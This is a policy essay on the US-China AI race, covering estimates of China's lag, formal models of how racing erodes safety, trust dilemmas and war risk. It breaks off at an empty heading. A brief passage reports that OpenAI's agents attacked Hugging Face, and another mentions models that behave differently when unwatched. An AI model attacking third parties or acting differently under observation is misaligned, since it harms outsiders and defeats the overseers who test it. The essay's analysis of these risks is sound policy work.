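Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". But it also put private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China.

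In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the best American model it tested solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. Zhipu claims its own model matched Mythos at finding security flaws in August 2026. If so, China's lag in that skill had shrunk to a few months by then.

These figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Stanford's 2.7% comes from a ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Most people ask ordinary questions, and when two models both answer them well, the votes split almost evenly. A user who asks for a recipe won't notice that one of the models could also carry out a week-long programming project. Harder tests can reveal larger gaps between models.

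Months are an imperfect unit too, since a seven-month lag is a bigger gap in ability when progress is quick.

All of these comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test. American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves or a few customers for months, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider than the gap between their products. Chinese developers can also make a model look better than it is by training it for well-known tests or on an American model's answers. American developers can train for the tests too, but developers who are behind have more to gain from copying a competitor's model.

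Another reason the investment ratio exaggerates the gap is that it leaves out Chinese government funds and much of what large companies on both sides spend from their own profits. Spending also doesn't translate directly into performance. If it did, Chinese models would be much further behind than any of the tests suggest.

From this evidence, I think China lags by several months, probably longer on the hardest tasks. Researchers at Chinese laboratories similarly told the Wall Street Journal that they trail by months or more. That is close enough for premise 2 to hold if AGI is still a few years away and progress stays steady, but the same lag could leave China very far behind if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

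### Six beliefs about Chinese strength

Many people in Washington think benchmarks don't fully capture China's strength in AI. "Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing", a ChinaTalk essay by the researcher Zilan Qian, describes six common beliefs about that strength. Three are that China has more of the inputs to AI, namely talent, electricity and data. The other three are that China is better at commercialising AI, getting the world to use its open-weight models, and spreading AI through its economy. Qian thinks people form these beliefs by mistaking plans for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. Each belief makes China seem about to catch up, regardless of its benchmark results.

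The belief about electricity has a solid basis, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two-thirds of its electricity. I don't find this very convincing, because a data centre depends on spare power nearby, not the national average per person. China also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly eight times as much as the United States did.

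Her other reply, that electricity is useless for AI without chips, is much better. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, launched in 2025, shows how the two can substitute for each other. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it beat Nvidia's comparable system on raw computing power while using about four times as much electricity. Cheap power makes that affordable. But Huawei also needed 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, and China is short of chips. An American export-control official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about as many as xAI already had at a single site in Memphis. So China does have an advantage in electricity, but for now its chip shortage limits what that advantage can do. The advantage would become much more worrying if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in large numbers.

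Qian cites good evidence against the claim that Chinese AI researchers are returning home in large numbers. That claim usually rests on a handful of famous researchers who left America for Chinese companies, such as Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist. But research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

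The 87% figure excludes researchers who never left China, and a 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked only there. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. She offers this as a sign of weakness, but a company that stays within months of the frontier with so few people doesn't seem to be short of good ones. China probably has enough talent to remain a close follower, though there is little sign that talent alone will put it ahead.

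### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

In his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to AGI with China was wrong from the start. Amadori and colleagues quote a version of the argument: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." On this view, the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of China to justify it. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it.

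According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. There is still no public evidence that such a project existed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because people could make it true by acting on it. Rendall and colleagues share this worry, arguing that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, and her account gives a small example of how this might happen. A Chinese participant at a meeting there told her that the plan's opening claim about a race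 for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

Transformer's article is not independent support for the argument, since its author wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The argument is also about AGI, and it is much less persuasive about AI in general, because China itself announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The evidence has also changed since 2025, when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could say that the race to AGI was between American companies. By the summer of 2026, a major Chinese developer was working on self-improving AI and Beijing was urging companies to match an American model. Together these make it harder to say that nobody in China is racing, though neither is a state crash programme. It is difficult to tell how much of this is a reaction to American racing, since American companies were also showing how valuable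 the technology had become.

### Reasons to worry anyway

Even if China isn't racing for AGI today, it could start, perhaps quickly. A dramatic American success in AI could push Xi to speed up China's efforts, as Hiroshima pushed Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme. One of ChinaTalk's three scenarios for how China might govern advanced AI is full nationalisation. This would be easier for a one-party state than for the American government, because courts are unlikely to stop it.

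If China suddenly decided to race, it would still need chips. In 2025 Epoch counted the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. If those shares were roughly right, Beijing would have had about a fifth of the American total even if it had seized every Chinese machine. The count was incomplete, and China may have hidden some machines, but it would have to have hidden a great many to close that gap. China's intentions can change quickly, but its supply of chips takes years to build, so an American government that worries about a sudden change of mind should watch the chips most closely.

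A Chinese AGI programme might already exist in secret. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* observes that the two governments and the companies have little incentive to disclose their progress, so outsiders can rarely tell where the competition stands until some event reveals it. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, but R1 surprised most people in Washington because they hadn't been paying attention. A month before releasing R1, DeepSeek had released the model it was built on, with a long technical report, and it had shown a preview of R1 in November.

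Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet show the secrecy and technology controls of a country in a race. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies have kept releasing powerful models for anyone to download, even though observers have predicted a clampdown ever since R1 came out. Giving away their best work would be strange in a race where second place is worth nothing. But China has reportedly told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and by November 2026 it had proposed limits on exports of its frontier models. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing and releasing open models, that would be a much stronger warning than another speech about strategic rivalry.

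A close follower also matters even if it isn't trying to win. People in Washington worry that a smaller American lead would help China in areas such as cyberattacks, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*. A Chinese model seven months behind can still find flaws in American hospitals' computers, whether or not its makers believed in AGI. Amodei adds that the size of the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down before Chinese ones pass them.

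I think Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is weakest against this reply, because the reply doesn't depend on what China wants. It is a good reason to protect American models from theft and to fix the hospitals' computers, but a much worse reason for a crash programme, because every better American model gives Chinese developers a better one to copy and, as Mythos showed, gives Beijing a new reason to hurry.

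## Why racing can lower safety: the formal models

Most safety precautions take time. If a company spends two months testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour, it releases the model two months later, and it can't use the staff and chips running the tests to build the next one. Economists and philosophers have built a few mathematical models of this trade-off between safety and speed. In most of them, nobody wants a disaster, but each competitor cuts precautions because it fears the others will. This is called a race to the bottom on safety. Rendall and colleagues fear that an American push to reach AGI first would start such a race, in regulation as well as in laboratories.

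### "Racing to the precipice"

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

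Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so it can take 0.2 more safety than the follower and still tie. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower has two options. It can overtake by choosing a safety level just under *s* − 0.2, which gives it roughly that chance of a success worth 1. Or it can stay behind, which gives it a chance *s* of seeing a rival's success, worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The follower stays behind as long as

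*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − lead, which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead ÷ *e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The table gives the chance of disaster for other combinations.

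| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Lead of 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Lead of 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The better team always wins here and the follower never builds anything, so all of the danger comes from the safety the leader gives up to stay ahead.

### Making rivals look closer or worse

The race framing can affect both numbers in the formula. Officials who say China is about to catch up make the lead look smaller, and officials who say a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship raise enmity. Suppose the lead is really 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity rose to 1 and everyone came to believe the lead was 0.2, the chance would be 80%.

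This is an application of the model, not one of its findings. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams who know each other's capabilities know them correctly, and nobody has measured how much a speech changes enmity. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) support part of the argument in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where they note that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and so increase the risk. American planners made that kind of mistake over the missile gap.

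Advocates of racing have two replies. First, warnings about China might persuade Congress to tighten chip controls, which would increase the real lead and so lower the risk in the formula. Second, the enmity may be justified. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the high risk comes from a real conflict rather than a misunderstanding, and officials can't remove it through talk.

The second reply is uncomfortable for advocates, though, because the race becomes more dangerous the more they insist that the winner will take everything. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, partly because it could lead to war.

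Companies may be able to reduce enmity more easily than states can. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to give away much of their profits if those profits become enormous. A company has less reason to mind losing if it expects to keep less from winning and expects the public to gain more whoever wins. It is hard to imagine the United States and China making a similar promise to share military dominance.

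### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before any team's capability is settled, comparing teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The next table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

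| What teams know | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually lowers safety because it makes a close rival more likely. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

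More surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from dropping one more precaution, since this probably won't change who wins but will certainly make its own AI more dangerous if it does win. Two teams that know they are close have more reason to cut safety, because a small cut can decide the race. But knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and skill matters little.

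With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full knowledge, each team can expect a payoff of about 0.29 before it learns who is ahead. If both could commit to total safety, each could expect 0.5. Racing therefore leaves both worse off, even by their own selfish standards.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Now public benchmarks rank new models within days, and analysts estimate China's lag in months. If their model is right, this added information has made the race more dangerous, although companies still keep some of their best systems private.

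Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that conclusion. In *Racing to the precipice*, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead vary the race's "decisiveness", meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves a country's chance of winning. When countries learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically cut safety. Overall, full information is safer than private information in their model unless the race is highly decisive. So the original warning about information depends partly on the assumption that even the smallest lead is enough to win.

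The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh add that it matters what competitors can learn about each other. Their 2026 paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while watching each other. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Information about a rival's strength can therefore encourage corner-cutting, but knowing whether the rival has slowed down can make mutual restraint possible. An AI company's published test results reveal more about its strength than about whether it has slowed down.

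### If developers can stop

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* can choose how carefully to build AI but not whether to build it, so one of them always finishes, even when the chance of disaster is 80%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause, and they could lose the profits they earn from the AI they already have.

In this model, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing, even when safety research advances almost as fast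 as the firms can advance AI.

This improves on the older model, and it means that extreme danger can lead competitors to hold back without anyone forcing them, but only if both firms agree on how great the danger is. Real developers disagree, and the one that worries least may keep going. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same pair, firms can also race on until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped.

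### Why safety research can backfire

States have to decide how to use a dangerous technology as well as whether to build it. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications couldn't stop them from responding. He knew this also made it easier for someone down the chain of command to start a nuclear war by mistake.

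*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster for both states more likely.

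They find that making the powerful version safer sometimes increases the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, each attempt to deploy the most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. When that chance is above about 20%, the states can settle into a pattern in which neither deploys it before mastering the technology. When it is below about 17%, both deploy it at every opportunity. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes each attempt safer but leads to many more attempts. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers buy better brakes and then drive faster.

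This doesn't mean safety research is generally harmful. Once states are deploying their most powerful systems, any improvement in safety reduces the risk, and states that are more hostile to each other reach that point sooner. The danger is that a partial fix may persuade a cautious government that the technology is now safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to wait until they can offer a large improvement, or to make a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

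The two models also differ on close races. In the older one, by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, either state has some chance of winning from behind, and the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still able to win. If it minds losing enough, it gambles on technology it barely understands. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't take this gamble.

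China is several months behind the American frontier and enmity between the two countries is high, which looks like this dangerous middle position. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from their model, such as that the United States should help China catch up or try to get further ahead. They suggest that it may work better to reduce enmity, which is the only change in their model that never increases the risk.

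### How many developers, and how fast

The American government can influence how many American companies are in the race, though it can't do much about how many countries are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

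Joining the race can still be rational, because a firm that stays out bears the risk of a disaster caused by someone else without any chance of the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This explanation fits company heads who warn about AI and build it anyway, and who may sincerely want a rule that binds their competitors too. But someone exaggerating the danger for publicity could behave the same way, so we can't determine from their behaviour which explanation is right.

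Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk also depends on the number of firms. A few firms may spend enough of the extra on safety to lower the risk, while with many firms the risk rises. This gives some support to merging American projects, though the model leaves out the danger of putting so much power in one place.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the problem for the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

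Gan separates two reasons companies go too fast. Each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and each ignores the risk to its rivals. Competition for the prize accounts for most of the difference in the main scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. He describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates.

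The comparison between policies is more useful. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Extra computing power speeds up safety research only to a point, and spending can't replace the additional years researchers would get from a longer race. The White House accord of September 2026 requires audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so it doesn't slow the race in the model.

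Slowing down helps only if people make progress on safety in the meantime. If they made none, and the danger came from having advanced AI in use at all, Gan's equations imply that the extra months would add to the risk.

### When rules help and when they hurt

In *To regulate or not* (2019), the computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues ask whether governments should regulate a race at all. In their model, companies choose in each round whether to follow safety procedures. Ignoring them is cheaper and faster, but the more often a company does it, the more likely it is to suffer a setback.

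When a race could be won soon, careless companies tend to beat careful ones, but this isn't always a reason to regulate. If setbacks are unlikely, society gains more from fast innovation than it loses from accidents. If setbacks are very likely, companies are careful out of self-interest. Regulation helps most when the risk is between these extremes, where carelessness benefits the company but not society. In a long race, companies may be too cautious, and a strict rule would make this worse.

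People who call AI an emergency because they think AGI is two years away are describing a short race, in which careless developers are most likely to win. On Han's account, a short timeline strengthens the case for safety rules unless the risks are very low or developers are already frightened enough to be careful. Many people who say AGI is near conclude instead that short timelines weaken the case for such rules.

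### Does safety always cost speed?

All of these models assume some conflict between safety and speed, but sometimes there is none. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a commenter objected that developers have to make AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in practice. With chatbots, for example, work on making AI do what people want also made it a better product. Researchers partly motivated by safety developed methods for training language models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size.

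*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper in the same line of work as Han's, models the chance that buyers find out which developers ignored safety and refuse their products. If that chance is high, caution can be the best commercial strategy.

But customers reward only the safety they can see. A bank will notice if a chatbot gives its clients wrong answers, but it is much less likely to notice that a developer skipped testing whether the model would help make a biological weapon or behave differently when nobody is watching. Developers would take the profitable precautions anyway, so the trade-off still applies to the rest. The numbers in *Racing to the precipice* need a more modest reading, though, because a developer that skipped every unprofitable precaution would still have taken the profitable ones, and its AI wouldn't be certain to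 cause a disaster.

### Who suffers from a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. This assumption fits a loss of control over superintelligence, but many accidents mainly hurt the careless developer, through lawsuits, lost customers or a ruined project.

A small change to their model shows how much this matters. Suppose a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and the other team then wins safely. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the follower has a good reason to wait and let the leader take the risk. The race still lowers safety, but only by about half as much, because the leader can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.6 before the follower prefers to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%.

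Stafford and colleagues also find that their main results hold when the harm falls on the state that deploys the technology. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War. The United States accepted these domestic losses while its armed forces rapidly adopted new aircraft.

In other cases the harm falls on outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not one of OpenAI's main rivals. Competing developers have even less reason to prevent that kind of harm unless courts or regulators make them pay for it.

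### Who chooses the safety level

Each team in these models is a single actor with one set of preferences. In a real company, the chief executive may want to release an AI system while the safety staff want another month of tests, and the result depends on who can overrule whom. Employees can also resign or talk to journalists, and they can take what they know to a competitor, which shrinks the lead.

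Treating a country as a team is even less realistic, because each company chooses its own safety level and the closest rivals of American companies are usually other American companies. Suppose the leading company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival, with an enmity of 0.3 between them, and 0.4 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1. By the formula in *Racing to the precipice*, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 against the Chinese company but only 0.33 against the American one. The American rival would then set the limit, and a bigger lead over China wouldn't make the leader any safer. The Chinese company would set the limit instead if the enmity towards it were high enough or its lag small enough.

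### People playing the game

Researchers can use models to work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but not to find out whether enmity between two companies is 0.2 or 0.9. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is zero if enmity is 0.2 and 78% if it is 0.9. To narrow this range, researchers would need to know how many weeks particular precautions take, and how companies handled testing when a competitor released something better.

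Experiments can at least test whether people respond to a race as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players who won or tied risked a setback. This risk rose the more often they had chosen the unsafe option, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

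The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and many chose the unsafe option even at 90%. Their general attitude to risk also didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. This result deserves the most weight because it held up in every version of the analysis, and it also fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. It just reached statistical significance in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Neither pattern was part of the original predictions, so another experiment should test both.

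Volunteers playing for small sums are also very different from company boards. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing a very similar game followed more extreme policies than people did, so even under nearly the same rules, the amount of caution depends a good deal on who is playing.

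## Whether rivals can hold back, and the risk of war

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment who responded to an unsafe choice with one of their own might have held back if they had trusted their opponent. Some competitors race because racing is their better option whatever the other side does, while others would gladly hold back if their rivals did too. An agreement between the United States and China has a much better chance if both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

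### Two dilemmas

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. This table gives one country's score for each outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival is scored the same way.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. A treaty doesn't help by itself, because each country would do better by breaking it.

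In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, for example because the winner might lose control of its AI or have to fight a war first.

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

With just these two numbers swapped, a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%.

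This makes beliefs about the rival very important, and a public claim can change them. Suppose each country is 60% confident that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back. Then a senior American official announces that China is racing. If American confidence falls to 40%, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the United States starts to race. Chinese officials also hear the announcement and can guess that the United States will respond by racing. China then starts racing even if it had no plans to, which makes the official's claim look correct. Each country ends up with 1 instead of 4.

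If China really was racing, though, the warning helped the United States by raising its score from 0 to 1. The danger of a self-fulfilling claim is therefore a reason to check the evidence before making it, but a poor reason to withhold good evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would have raced even without the warning, so people who blame talk of a race for causing one are assuming a trust dilemma.

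Chinese officials can also look at what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is odd for a government set on winning a race to superintelligence.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries do face a trust dilemma. They take two assumptions from people who want to race and ask what else follows from them. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

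If both are true, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before the Americans finish it, because afterwards would be too late. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this:

- China might not realise what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either.
- The United States might keep its project secret, which is hard to do with enormous data centres.
- China might expect to win, but only in a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

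Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

Besides the risk of war, they raise two familiar objections to racing: very rapid progress makes AI harder to control, and superintelligence would concentrate power even in a democracy.

In the paper's numerical example, a country scores 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table matches the text only if the second country's score comes first in each pair.) With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will, so inspectors wouldn't have to be close to perfect.

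The 11% threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If lone restraint means permanent subjection to a rival and scores −8, the country needs 53% confidence that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad as subjection. If a mutual race scores −7, the threshold returns to 11%. So their argument works only if losing is just slightly worse than a mutual race, and most advocates of racing think losing is far worse.

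Another of their examples shows how fear can prevent restraint. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that abstaining carries a 20% chance that China gets it or loses control of it. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the risk of abstaining to below 10%.

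### Readers who don't share the fear

A government that is confident it can control superintelligence no longer minds winning the race alone, so its payoffs resemble those in the prisoner's dilemma. The risk of a Chinese attack might still restrain it, but only if Chinese leaders also believe that superintelligence would be decisive.

Katzke and Futerman reply that if China isn't worried it won't race, so the United States has no need to race. That doesn't follow, because a rival that is unworried today could become worried later, as Aschenbrenner expects China to, and a government might want to finish before it has competition. A government might also want dominance for its own sake, a motive that Katzke and Futerman exclude by assuming that states seek only security. They could say that China would surely become worried as the project neared completion, which is plausible if completion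 takes years and the data centres are visible, but less so if the last stage takes weeks.

The danger that concentrated power poses to citizens won't necessarily discourage such a government either, because the people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power.

The trap therefore applies to a government only if it fears losing control, or if its rival is both frightened and able to strike. One government that is confident of keeping control is enough to prevent restraint on both sides. If China knows that the United States will race regardless, China's best choice is to race too, even if it would have preferred an agreement.

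Katzke and Futerman think rational governments would hardly need to enforce an agreement to hold back, since each would know the other had no reason to cheat. But that requires each to know how the other rates the dangers. President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and China's foreign ministry has called American warnings fearmongering. Officials on each side could reasonably wonder whether the other is frightened enough to keep the agreement.

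### How a race could lead to war

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps for its own safety, other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind, even if none of them wants a war. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may well mean this defensively. But a model that can find flaws in American computers to fix them can also find flaws in Chinese ones, so a Chinese general can't easily tell defence from preparation for attack.

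Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this could end in war. Armed forces that automate their decisions leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a sudden attack might even automate the decision to launch them. The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack had killed the leadership.

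Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments can look at the same evidence, reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both go to war expecting to win. Hackers may already control one government's communications without its knowledge.

Fear of a sudden shift in power gives a state a reason to attack even when it is fairly content with its current position. If its leaders think they will be at a rival's mercy in two years, they may prefer to fight now. The rival's promises don't remove the fear, because nothing would force the rival to keep them once it was dominant.

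Rendall and colleagues are fairly sceptical that this would lead to a preventive attack. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become more likely if it were obvious that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

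Katzke and Futerman worry more, because an attacker might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. They cite a war game about AI in which players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players risk nothing and the designers built the game around a technology that could threaten every other state.

A technological rivalry could also lead to a war over Taiwan, which is a more familiar danger. China claims the island, and most of the best AI chips come from its factories. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. American export controls may add to the danger, because a war that stopped the factories would hurt China less if it couldn't buy their best chips anyway. Such a war would also badly hurt American AI companies, which gives Washington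 another reason to defend the island. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that when the two leaders met in November 2026, Xi urged Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support its independence.

### Do arms races cause wars?

Political scientists have tried to test whether arms races lead to war by counting past disputes. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had split the two world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different definitions, only about a quarter of disputes that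 followed a mutual build-up led to war.

Both studies covered only countries already in a dispute, so they would have missed an arms race that prevented disputes by making both sides cautious. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by studying long-standing rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

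This research does not settle whether arms races cause wars. Countries also arm because they expect a war, and the most expensive arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, never led to direct war between them. The research is moderate evidence that arms races are dangerous, but it covers soldiers, ships and military budgets, and a race between AI laboratories may work differently.

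### Deterrence by sabotage

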